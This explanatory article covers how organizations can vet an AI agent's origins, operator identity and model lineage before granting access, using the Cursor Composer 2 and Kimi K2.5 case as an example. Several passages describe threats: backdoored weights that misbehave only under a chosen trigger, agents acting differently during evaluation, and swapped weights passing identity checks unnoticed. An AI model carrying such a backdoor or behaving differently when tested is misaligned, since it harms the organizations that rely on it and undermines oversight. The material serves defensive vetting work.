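# Vetting an AI agent's origins before giving it access

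## What an organization needs to know about an agent before trusting it

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files or calling other systems. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use, whereas older automation follows a fixed script. The agent repeatedly plans a step, takes it, reads the result and adjusts. Anthropic's example is an agent that files a company's travel expenses. It reads photographed receipts, picks out the amounts and submits each claim through the company's software. If the software flags a hotel bill for exceeding a limit, the agent may ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again.

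An agent that files expenses needs an account in the expense system, and one that repairs software needs permission to change the code. Vetting an agent means finding out, before granting such access, where the agent comes from, what others have done to it and who is responsible for it.

### The parts of an agent

A reviewer has four things to look at: the agent's weights, its harness, its credentials and its operator.

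A model's weights are the numbers that are set during training and determine its behaviour. Composer 2, which the code-editor company Cursor made for its programming agent, has 1.04 trillion of them, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). A checkpoint is one saved version of a model's weights. Many developers build on an existing model instead of training one from scratch. In fine-tuning, they train the existing model, called the base model, further for a particular purpose. In distillation, they train a new model on the outputs of an old one. Open-weight models make this easy because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A model's lineage is its ancestry and everything that anyone has since done to its weights.

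The harness is the software around the model: its standing instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Anthropic counts the tools and the computing environment as separate parts, but a reviewer can assess them all together because each requires reading code and configuration. The harness matters as much as the model. Leon Staufer, who led a survey of deployed agents, points out in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that safety-critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model. For example, a model that is harmless in a chat window can do real damage if its harness lets it delete files.

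A credential is a key, token or certificate that lets the agent into a system. The operator is the person or organization that runs the agent and is responsible for it.

### Why control of the weights amounts to use of the access

Suppose an agent has an account that can approve payments. At each step, the harness sends the model the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model uses its weights to compute a reply, and if the reply contains a command, the harness carries it out under the agent's credential. The payment system checks the credential, finds it valid and pays. No step checks whether the command served the operator's purpose or somebody else's. Whoever set the weights therefore determined which commands the model gives in which circumstances, without needing a password or a connection to the company's network.

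*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), by cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a similar problem. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits the agent's privileges. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because every entry carries the name of a trusted agent. The agencies compare a compromised agent to an insider threat, meaning someone who abuses access that the organization granted on purpose. An attacker could do more by compromising the agent's weights, because they shape every decision the agent makes, whereas a tool is involved in only some of its work.

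An agent with altered weights still cannot exceed its account's permissions, and a harness that holds large payments for human approval will stop some bad ones. But an agent allowed to change source code can also put a subtle flaw into it, because permissions restrict the kinds of action an agent can take, not their quality. A trial period provides little assurance either, because training can hide a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only under a condition its author chose.

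### What employers check, and the equivalent for an agent

Organizations already have a routine for deciding whom to let into their systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out a formal version in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), its catalogue of security controls for federal agencies. Under the personnel screening control, PS-3, an organization screens individuals before authorizing their access to a system and rescreens them under conditions it defines. Before that, under PS-2, the organization gives every position a risk designation based on the damage that misconduct in that position could do. The designation determines how deep the investigation goes.

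NIST largely leaves open what the screening should include, giving background investigations and agency checks as examples. Employers commonly confirm a candidate's identity, review past jobs and education, call references and look for disqualifying facts, and each of these checks has a counterpart for an agent. To find disqualifying facts, CISA's *Resources for Onboarding and Employment Screening* (2024), a fact sheet from the US cyber security agency, directs employers to FBI identity-history summaries and federal court records, among other sources.

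| Item | Question about an employee | Question about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Is this the person named on the documents? | Who operates the agent, and which exact weights drive it? |
| History | Where has the person worked and studied? | Which base model does it descend from, and who has trained or edited it since? |
| References | Do former employers confirm the account? | Does any evidence besides the vendor's word support the account? |
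| Disqualifying facts | Is there, for example, a relevant conviction? | Is there a backdoor, a tampered file or an ancestor that the organization does not allow? |
| Re-screening | Has the set interval passed, or has the person changed posts? | Have the weights, the harness or the operator changed? |

Most agents come from outside the organization, so NIST's control for contractors, PS-7, is in some ways a closer fit. It requires outside providers to report when staff who hold the organization's credentials leave or transfer, so that the organization can withdraw those credentials in time. A similar rule for agents would require vendors to report every change of model.

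No official version of these controls exists for agents yet, so an organization that wants to screen agents has to adapt rules written for people. NIST is working on "overlays", which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system, and plans one for single agents and another for groups of agents. In October 2026 it renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, after an executive order required agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The only overlay text available then was an annotated outline for predictive AI, from January.

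### Where the comparison breaks

The steps for vetting employees carry over well to agents: checking first, scaling the check to the possible damage, checking again later, and withdrawing access when something is wrong. The reason for vetting carries over too. In an essay for the technology publisher O'Reilly, an author from the software company Redpanda argues that employers could give a database administrator broad permissions because hiring had already filtered for trustworthiness. Agents now get similarly broad permissions without going through such a filter. (The author discloses that Redpanda builds products for governing agents.) But agents differ from employees in ways that change how the checks work, and some of these differences help the reviewer.

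Anyone who has an agent's files can run many copies of it. If all the copies share one identity, the Redpanda author notes, nobody can tell an authorized copy from a rogue clone, so each running copy needs its own credential. But a finding about one copy's weights holds for every copy with identical weights, so an organization doesn't have to repeat that part of the vetting. It can check whether two weight files match by comparing their hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the files.

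People change slowly, and screening rules reflect that. FedRAMP, the programme that authorizes cloud services for US federal agencies, requires a new investigation in the fifth year for a top secret clearance, the tenth for secret and the fifteenth for confidential, according to the copy of its rules in Cloudaware's *PS-3 Personnel Screening (L)(M)(H)*. But a vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight while the account name stays the same, and screening every few years is too infrequent to catch such a change. An organization has to re-screen the agent whenever the model changes, so somebody has to notice the change or report it.

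A reviewer who holds an agent's weights can examine it more closely than an employer can examine a job candidate. The reviewer can read every weight, compare the weights with those of another model, and run the model thousands of times on chosen inputs, restarting it each time so that it has no memory of earlier trials. This advantage is limited because nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its weights the way a programmer can read source code, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

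Finally, an agent has no legal liability of its own. An employee who lies to an investigator risks dismissal, a lawsuit and in some cases prosecution, and NIST requires a formal sanctions process for staff who break security rules. The O'Reilly essay argues that these consequences push people to tell the truth, and that agents face no similar pressure. An agent's own account of its origins is therefore nearly worthless as evidence. A person or company has to be liable instead, and it may be hard to say which. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, which summarizes a survey of 30 widely used agents, describes a chain in which model providers supply agent builders, who supply the organizations that deploy the agents, with no single party clearly responsible.

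### Three situations that decide what a reviewer can check

Everything in the table above is worth asking about any agent. The number of answers a reviewer can check depends mainly on who holds the model's weights.

A reviewer can check the most when the organization has the weights on its own machines, either because the model is open-weight or because the vendor has delivered a copy. The reviewer can then compute hashes, check signatures, compare the model with its supposed parent and search it for backdoors. The organization also decides when the model changes.

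When a vendor hosts the model, the reviewer can test the agent's behaviour from outside and read what the vendor discloses, which tends to be little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, lists public information about 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. For 25 of them, the developers disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 the researchers found no information on third-party testing. Some developers may test without publishing the results, and a large customer can demand documents that the public never sees. A harder problem is that the vendor may not hold the weights either. Most of the agents in the index ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a customer's question about training history may need an answer from a company it has no contract with. If the host supports remote attestation, a hardware-signed report of the software a computer has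 loaded, it can make up for part of what the customer cannot see.

The reviewer has the least information when another organization's agent asks for access, as when a customer's purchasing agent tries to place orders through a supplier's website. The supplier has no agreement with the agent's vendor and may not know that it is dealing with an agent. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing AI status by default for 21 of the 30 agents. Six presented themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests cryptographically, so that a website could confirm where they came from. That signature identifies the sender but doesn't show which weights produced the request or who has altered them.

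### An example agent and its vendor's five claims

A hypothetical vendor sells a coding agent. It downloaded an open-weight model, fine-tuned it on programming work and built a harness around it. The vendor hosts the model on its own servers but will give customers a copy of the weights to examine. A company wants the agent to fix bugs in its products, so the vendor asks for write access to the company's source code. One bad change to that code could reach everyone who uses those products.

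Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without disclosing that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to Kimi employees, while eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users who spotted references to Kimi. Cursor then confirmed it and said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute. Its successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same weights, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the data for its further training as undisclosed. An undisclosed base model is not a sign of sabotage, but for a time customers were letting an agent work on their code without knowing what its model was built on.

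The invented vendor is more forthcoming. It makes five claims:

1. It operates the agent and answers for what the agent does.
2. The model descends from the open-weight base model that the vendor names.
3. The training history is complete: the vendor fine-tuned the model as its records describe, on the data they list, and nobody has changed the weights since.
4. The vendor screened the finished model for backdoors and found none.
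5. The model running on its servers, the one that will answer the company's requests, is the model that the other claims describe.

The claims depend on one another. A clean scan of the company's copy is useless if the servers run a different checkpoint. The Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance recommends that agents prove cryptographically that they are running expected and unmodified code, but for this agent the proof would also have to cover the weights, since an attacker could swap them without changing the code. The vendor may also be honest but mistaken. If it downloaded a doctored copy of the base model under the right name, it can state the ancestry in good faith, keep accurate records of its own fine-tuning, and still pass on whatever the copy contained.

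## Identifying the operator who answers for the agent

The invented vendor first claims that it operates the coding agent and answers for what the agent does. To check this, the company has to connect a program on somebody else's server to a party it can contact and, if necessary, sue. Company registers and contracts identify the legal entity and the person responsible within it. Two technical standards, both older than today's agents, supply the rest of the connection: SPIFFE gives the running program an identity, and OAuth records whose authority it carries.

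### From a legal entity to a running program

A reviewer first confirms in the company register that the vendor exists, then checks that whoever signs the contract has authority to bind the company. Many firms also have a Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code in a public database that the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF among the bodies building ways to verify agents. A register entry doesn't show which cryptographic keys belong to the company, so the vendor has to hand over its public key through a channel the customer already trusts, such as the signed contract.

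The next step is to name a person who answers for the agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity. A commentator in Enterprise Security Tech's coverage of the guidance adds that each agent needs a human owner, who signs off what it may do, which systems it may touch and which risks it may take. The coding agent needs two such people, one at the vendor who can switch it off and one at the company who approved its access and can withdraw it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) asserts that most organizations cannot say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm, though its introduction gives no figure for this.

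The running software then needs a way to prove which program it is. A password is a poor solution because it has to be stored where the program can read it, and other programs may be able to read it too. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) avoids this by having the surrounding infrastructure confirm the program's identity. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, describes how SPIFFE's reference software, SPIRE, does this. SPIRE runs a small helper on each machine. When a program requests an identity, the helper checks facts the program cannot easily fake: the user account it runs under, its service account, the hash of the container image (the packaged software) it started from, and the cloud machine it runs on. SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or token in the program's name only if these facts match an entry that an administrator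 registered earlier, so a rogue program on the same machine would not receive one.

OAuth, a standard for granting permission, lets one website read a person's calendar on another without learning the password. An authorization server issues an access token, a signed record of what the holder may do, and the service that stores the data checks it. OAuth's designers assumed that a person would be present to consent and that one program would then call one service. But an agent may act hours after anyone was last present, so developers have added "on behalf of" tokens, which name the person and the agent separately.

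### What passes between the parties in one request

Suppose Dana, an engineer at the company, asks the vendor's agent to fix a bug in the billing software. With both standards in place, the exchange would go roughly like this.

1. The agent's program starts on the vendor's server. SPIRE checks it and issues a certificate naming it as the vendor's coding agent.
2. Dana signs in at her company and starts the task. The harness receives a token that represents her.
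3. The agent sends Dana's token and its own certificate to the company's authorization server, and asks to write to the billing code.
4. The server checks that the certificate comes from an authority the company has accepted for this vendor, that Dana's token is valid, and that she may delegate this permission. It then issues a new token.
5. The agent sends its code change to the code server with the new token, and signs the request with a private key that only the agent should hold.
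6. The code server checks the token and the signature, accepts the change, and logs Dana and the agent as separate parties.

The new token might contain these fields:

| Field | Content in this case | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Dana | Whose authority the agent carries |
| Actor | The vendor's coding agent | Which software is calling |
| Scope | Write to the billing code | What the agent may do |
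| Audience | The code server | Where the token is valid |
| Expiry | A few minutes from now | When the token stops working |
| Confirmation key | Fingerprint of the agent's public key | Who may use the token |

If the agent had reused Dana's token, the log would show Dana changing the code. The confirmation key protects against token theft. Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it, but a token bound to a key also requires a fresh signature made with that key, covering details such as the address and time of the request. A thief who finds the token in a log file therefore cannot use it from another machine.

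If Dana has gone home when the agent needs approval, another OAuth-based method, called CIBA, can send a prompt to her phone. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with the number of requests agents make. People may also stop reading the prompts. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, compares this to attacks in which criminals send login prompts until a tired user presses "allow".

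The payments company Block already runs SPIFFE and OAuth together in production, according to Otsuka and colleagues, so the design is practical. Step 4 is harder when the parties don't know each other, because a service that receives an outside agent's certificate usually has no reason to trust whoever issued it. The vendor and the company can settle this in their contract, but a supplier has no contract with an unknown customer who sends a purchasing agent.

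### Earlier proposals and NIST's project

Researchers proposed identity documents for AI systems before agents were common in business. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) suggested giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, an ID that anyone dealing with it could use to look up associated information. A user could check whether the system had a safety certification, and an investigator could find out whom to contact after an incident. Chan and colleagues thought the case for IDs was strongest where a system could have large effects, for example by making financial transactions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) extended OAuth with credentials for agents. Its aim, as quoted by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, was to let people delegate to agents and restrict what the agents may do, while keeping a clear chain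 of accountability. Later standards work has mostly followed South's group in concentrating on whose authority an agent carries, rather than on facts about the system itself.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper published in February 2026 by NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can work for agents. Access systems would distinguish agents from people, grant each agent limited rights, link it to the user it acts for, log its actions under its own identity, and track where its prompts and input data came from. The candidate standards include SPIFFE, OAuth and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, which itself relies on OAuth. The possible test cases are office work, security analysis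 and software development, and the last would fit the invented vendor's agent well.

Much of the paper consists of questions to the public, and they show how much was unsettled:

- What information is essential to an agent's identity, and should it be fixed or change with each task?
- Should an identity be tied to particular hardware, software or organizational boundaries?
- How can an agent prove its authority for a specific action?
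- How can anyone set minimal permissions for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict?
- How can logs tie an action back to a human's authorization, so that nobody can later deny it?

None of the questions mentions the model's weights or ancestry, though a respondent could raise them under "essential information". Booth and colleagues also left external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. That is a reasonable way to keep a first project small, but it excludes the agents a reviewer knows least about.

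The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). One was *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) from SpruceID, a company that sells digital identity software. SpruceID recommends giving each agent a long-lived identity, tied to its owner and its hardware and software environment, and issuing short-lived permissions for each task. It wants every permission to be traceable to a legal person, meaning a human or an organization. SpruceID also objects to asking a human for a new OAuth connection at each interaction, and would rather have agents carry signed permissions that any service can check. This would reduce the number of prompts, and it would also suit SpruceID's products.

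NIST reported in its August post what it had learned from the comments. Most of the problems it describes are old: shared passwords, keys that never expire, permissions that are too broad, and agents running under an employee's own account. In September NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and in October Booth and three co-authors published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The abstract for Galluzzo's talk on 10 November still described the demonstration as planned. NIST intends to publish a practice guide with worked examples, but a company vetting an agent in December 2026 has to assemble its own procedure. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledges that federal agencies also have no unified system for establishing an agent's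 identity.

### Why a valid identity says little about the weights

The worked example makes the main weakness easy to test. Suppose that a week after the company approves the agent, someone replaces the weights on the vendor's server with a backdoored checkpoint. Dana then asks for another bug fix, and the six steps run again.

SPIRE checks the user account, the service account, the container image and the cloud machine. The image holds the harness, but large models usually sit in separate storage because they take up hundreds of gigabytes, or they run on another company's servers. The image's hash is therefore unchanged, and SPIRE issues the certificate. Dana's token, the new token and the signature are all valid. The code server accepts the change and correctly records that the vendor's agent made it for Dana, even though the change may contain a flaw that the attacker chose.

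Otsuka and colleagues conclude that every authentication method they reviewed verifies the container of an identity, such as a certificate or token, but not the weights, the standing instructions or the purpose of the next action. Their survey later states that a credential proves which model is running, but that can be true only if someone has specifically tied the credential to the model. Documents that describe models don't solve this problem. A model card, in which a developer describes a model's training data and test results, has no cryptographic link to the model on the server. An Agent Card, which agents publish under Google's A2A protocol to introduce themselves to other agents, can carry a signature, but the operator writes the card and no outsider confirms the model's origin.

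If the vendor packed the model's weights into the container image, swapping them would change the image's hash, and SPIRE would refuse the certificate. Otsuka and colleagues also describe a research proposal, the Zero-Trust Identity Framework, that puts a hash of the model's parameters into the agent's identity document, so any edit to the model invalidates the identity. With either method, a dishonest vendor, or an intruder with administrator rights, can register the new hash along with the new weights, because the vendor runs SPIRE and decides which hashes count as correct. The customer is protected against accidents and low-level intruders but must still trust the vendor, unless the hash comes from hardware that the vendor does not control. Signed build records can show how the files were produced, but SPIFFE and OAuth don't cover those either.

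One practical reason for leaving the weights out is that operators want an agent to keep its name when they update its model, just as an employee keeps a staff number after a training course. A stable name makes logs easier to follow over the years, but it leaves the company relying on the vendor's promise to report model changes.

Knowing the operator is still valuable because it gives the company someone to hold to such promises. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, considers liability perhaps the strongest reason to identify agents. But Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, and note that the EU's AI Act does not settle who is responsible when a delegated agent exceeds its mandate. The contract therefore has to name the responsible party and specify what that party must disclose.

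### When the credential points to the wrong party

In practice, a credential often fails to identify even the right software and company, as the example has assumed it does, most commonly because several agents share a key. In a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, which Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organizations treated agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, the fixed codes that programs use to call a service. As NIST explains in its August post, such a key doesn't prove identity, because any person or program that has it can make the call. Keys also tend to end up in configuration files and logs. The vendor should therefore give each running copy of the agent its own credential, bound to a private key.

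Sub-agents are harder to deal with. The coding agent might hand the testing to a second agent, which asks a third to look up documentation. Each handover should pass on fewer permissions than the one before, a rule known as scope attenuation. OAuth handles a single handover well. Its token-exchange standard, RFC 8693, also allows a token to list earlier actors, but services may not base access decisions on that list. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that can prove which human authorized an action after three or four handovers. Services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions, so they cannot automatically check that each handover narrows them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, by South and co-authors, already included delegation between agents among its use cases.

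An Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft that combines SPIFFE and OAuth for agents is meant to help, but when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026, its section on security considerations read "TODO Security". Flanagan reports that in November, IETF working groups were still discussing how to separate the identity of a piece of software from that of one running copy. In the meantime, the company can require every sub-agent to request a narrower token from the company's own authorization server, and refuse any sub-agent that presents a token issued to another agent. This slows the work somewhat, but the company then has its own record of each link in the chain. The reviewer should also ask which model each sub-agent uses, because a vendor may run a carefully vetted model as the main agent and pass routine work to a cheaper one that nobody has examined.

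A reseller can put its own brand on another firm's agent, run the harness under its own certificate and send every request to the original maker. The certificate correctly identifies the reseller, but the reseller may be unable to say who trained the model or when it last changed. The buyer therefore needs a contract that names every company between itself and the model's weights and makes the reseller liable for the others' failures. Some vendors sell "know your agent" checks, modelled on the identity checks that banks run on customers. Otsuka and colleagues point out that approving one agent does not constrain any agent it delegates to.

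A front company defeats the procedure more thoroughly, because it can pass every check without lying. It has a register entry, a director, a signing key and a working SPIRE server, but may have no assets and an undisclosed owner. Legal Entity Identifier records can name a parent company, but not the individuals who ultimately own it. The threat is plausible, since Kurtz and Krawiecka count North Korean identity fraud among the state operations that already exploit weak controls of this kind. A reviewer has to use ordinary commercial diligence to find out who owns the vendor, how long it has traded, which customers will vouch for it, and whether it has the money or insurance to pay for damage. Otsuka and colleagues make a related point about systems that refuse any agent without company-issued credentials. These systems sort agents by their operators' resources, so they exclude honest hobbyists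 while admitting well-funded fraudsters.

### The argument for agents that do not reveal their users

Better identification of agents could expose the people who use them. Flanagan imagines someone telling an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline would learn much more from those instructions than from a visit to its website. If the agent also carried the same identifier everywhere, several services could combine their records to learn about the person's health, finances and plans. Flanagan mainly objects to identifiers that allow such matching. A service can verify that an agent has permission to do something without learning who granted it.

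Two industry coalitions argued to NIST that somebody must be able to trace an agent when it causes harm. As Kotz summarizes their position in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, organizations must be able to reconstruct a failure and assign responsibility, which requires durable logs that separate what the human intended from what the agent did. An agent that nobody can trace leaves no such record, and its operator has less reason to be careful.

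Cryptography can partly meet the demands of both privacy and accountability. With a zero-knowledge proof, an agent can show that it holds a valid credential without revealing its contents. The issuer could keep the user's name on file and release it only under a court order. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that the pattern of checks remains visible even when the contents are hidden, and that investigators need to link events that must be kept separate to protect privacy. They know of no framework that achieves both.

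Identifying the operator conflicts little with privacy when an agent needs write access to source code. Dana is acting as an employee, and her company already knows who she is. The vendor is a business asking to be trusted, so it has a weak claim to anonymity. The privacy argument is much stronger for a private person's shopping agent. A shop can usually accept an order once it has proof of authorization and payment, without a name that could link the customer's orders across shops. Otsuka and colleagues suggest research along these lines, with strong credentials required only for high-risk decisions.

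## Obtaining a declaration of the model's ancestry

The company now knows who is responsible for the coding agent, so it can ask that party to put the model's ancestry in writing. The vendor named a base model in its second claim and promised a complete training history in its third. A written declaration breaks those claims into statements specific enough to test, and gives the company a record to cite if one of them is false. Some vendors don't disclose even the base model, and the law seldom entitles a customer to more than they disclose.

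### What a complete declaration contains

A complete declaration covers the base model as well as any later training, added files and software around the model, because these can all change what an agent does. The last column shows what the fictional vendor might enter.

| Item | Why it belongs in the declaration | The vendor's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and version | One name can cover several releases, so the vendor should identify the exact files | Example-Base 3.0, with file hashes |
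| Later training | Each round can add or remove behaviour | One round of fine-tuning on 200,000 bug fixes |
| Adapters | These small add-on files change a model's behaviour without altering its main files | None |
| Merges | Combining the weights of several models produces a model with several parents | None |
| Compression | Storing weights at lower precision saves memory but changes the hashes and sometimes the behaviour | 16-bit in the customer's copy, 8-bit on the vendor's servers |
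| Teacher models | A model can pick up traits from other models whose outputs it trained on | Example-Teacher 2 wrote half of the explanations in the bug-fix data |
| Tokenizer | It splits text into the numbered pieces that the model reads | Same as the base model |
| Chat template | It arranges instructions and messages into one text, and an edited template can insert a hidden instruction | Changed to support the agent's tools |
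| Harness | The same weights can act differently under another version | Version 4.1, with its hash |

The compression entry shows that an 8-bit version of the model will answer the company's requests, but the company will examine a 16-bit copy. The two have different hashes even if the vendor is honest, so the company should ask for the 8-bit files as well.

The vendor knows its own training first-hand, but for anything earlier it can only repeat what the base model's developer published. Each entry should therefore show whether the vendor did the work itself, copied the information from a supplier, or doesn't know. For teacher models in particular, "none" and "unknown" mean different things, and a blank could mean either.

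### Recording the ancestry in CycloneDX or SPDX

Software companies already exchange lists of ingredients, called bills of materials, so that customers can quickly find out whether a product contains a component with a newly discovered flaw. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX did so in 2024. Part of a CycloneDX file for the invented vendor's model could look like this, with the hashes shortened:

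```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "Example-Coder",
      "version": "1.2",
      "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c..." } ],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          {
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
            "name": "Example-Base",
            "version": "3.0",
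            "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "41d7..." } ]
          }
        ],
        "notes": "One round of fine-tuning. Teacher: Example-Teacher 2."
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "approach": { "type": "supervised" },
          "datasets": [ { "type": "dataset", "name": "Bug fixes, May 2026" } ]
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The "pedigree" block lists the model's ancestors, each with a name, version and hash. An ancestor can have its own pedigree, so one file can trace a lineage back several generations. A merged model has more than one ancestor. The vendor would add the tokenizer, chat template and harness as further components.

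SPDX stores the same facts as relationships between items. It has relationship types for a model's descent from another model and for its training data. A vendor can also mark its list of relationships as complete, incomplete or not asserted, and CycloneDX has a similar marking. If vendors used these markings, a blank entry would no longer be ambiguous.

Neither CycloneDX 1.6 nor SPDX 3.0 has a dedicated field for teacher models. The vendor has to mention them in a free-text note, as above, or in the description of the training data, where software can't reliably find them. A more serious weakness is that most fields are optional. CycloneDX requires only a type and a name for each component, so a file that listed a machine-learning model called "Composer 2" and nothing else about it would be valid. The contract should list the fields the company wants, since a vendor could satisfy a general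 request for "an AI bill of materials" with an almost empty file.

In recent cases, developers have left out the base model, the data used for later training, and the teacher models. They have reasons to withhold these details, which can expose a trade secret, undercut the marketing or reveal a breach of another company's terms. A bill of materials is also only the vendor's claim. A signature can show who made the claim, but somebody still has to test whether it is true.

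### How Kimi K2.5 came to light in Composer 2

Cursor's launch of Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 shows how a vendor can describe a model at length without naming its parent. Cursor advertised "frontier-level coding intelligence", according to VentureBeat. eWeek reports that the launch post credited the improvement to Cursor's first "continued pretraining" run. Continued pretraining gives an existing model more of the kind of training it began with, so the post implied that Composer 2 had a parent. Co-founder Aman Sanger also told Bloomberg that the model had trained exclusively on code and wouldn't be able to write poems, The Decoder reported. At most, that could describe Cursor's own part of the training, because the parent, Kimi K2.5, is a general model that also handles images and video.

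A developer who goes by Fynn on X found the parent model within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that relays messages and lets its owner read them. One outgoing request contained the identifier `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. Anysphere makes Cursor, and "kimi-k2p5" is Kimi K2.5. "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. "0317" is probably 17 March, two days before the launch. Two US House committees that later investigated also credited the discovery to an independent developer rather than Moonshot's staff.

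The discovery depended on luck. Fynn noted that the previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it in Composer 2 as well. Cursor could also have given the model any identifier it liked.

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed the base model the same day. Sanger called the omission "a miss" and said Cursor would name the base of its next model. Moonshot said it was proud that Kimi provided the foundation. It also said Cursor had access through an authorized commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models.

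Moonshot's licence requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently, according to the blog post *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*. Cursor's interface showed only "Composer 2", and VentureBeat suggested that Cursor may not have met the requirement at first. The arrangement with Fireworks could have replaced that condition, so the missing name does not prove a breach.

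Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report*, from the same month, fills in many of the missing entries. It also shows how many questions remain after a vendor names the base model.

| Item | What Cursor reports | What a buyer could ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Kimi K2.5, chosen after internal tests of coding knowledge and related skills | Which files, with which hashes? |
| Continued pretraining | Three phases, on data consisting mostly of code | Where did the data come from? |
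| Added parts | New layers that predict several steps ahead, to speed up replies | Would the copy we examine include them? |
| Teacher models | The main model taught the new layers | Did the training data include any other model's outputs? |
| Reinforcement learning | Realistic coding sessions in the same harness as the product, with extra rewards for style and communication | Which behaviours did you reward or penalize? |
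| Precision | Continued pretraining in an 8-bit format | Does the faster version, which is the default, use the same weights? |

A buyer who read the launch post closely could have asked which model Cursor had continued to pretrain. A few other questions would have brought out most of the rest:

- Did you train the model from scratch? If not, which checkpoint did you start from, and under what licence?
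- Which company runs the model, and can it read our code?
- Did you train on the outputs of any other model?
- Will you tell us before you change the base model?

A vendor may refuse to answer, but a refusal is itself useful to a company that is deciding whether to grant write access.

### Undeclared distillation

Even an honest vendor depends on what its supplier disclosed. In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of training on the outputs of American models without permission. The agencies acknowledge that distillation is a common and legitimate technique, but they object to the scale and the methods. By their account, the companies have collected billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, since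 late 2024. To get around regional blocks and terms of use, the companies sent requests through resellers and a grey market of proxies, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

The advisory states that Moonshot used data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train Kimi K2, and data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Its account of Moonshot does not mention K2.5. But Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2 further, so GPT-4o's outputs may have influenced Composer 2 through K2 and K2.5. Whether they did depends on which K2 checkpoint Moonshot started from and whether that checkpoint had already been trained on the GPT-4o data. A declaration that named only Kimi K2.5 would not reveal this possible influence.

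The advisory is weak evidence for any particular model's lineage. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, after that period and well after R1 came out. The mistake doesn't refute the general accusation, but it makes the model-by-model lists hard to rely on. China rejects the accusation entirely. PBS reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called a similar White House accusation from April groundless.

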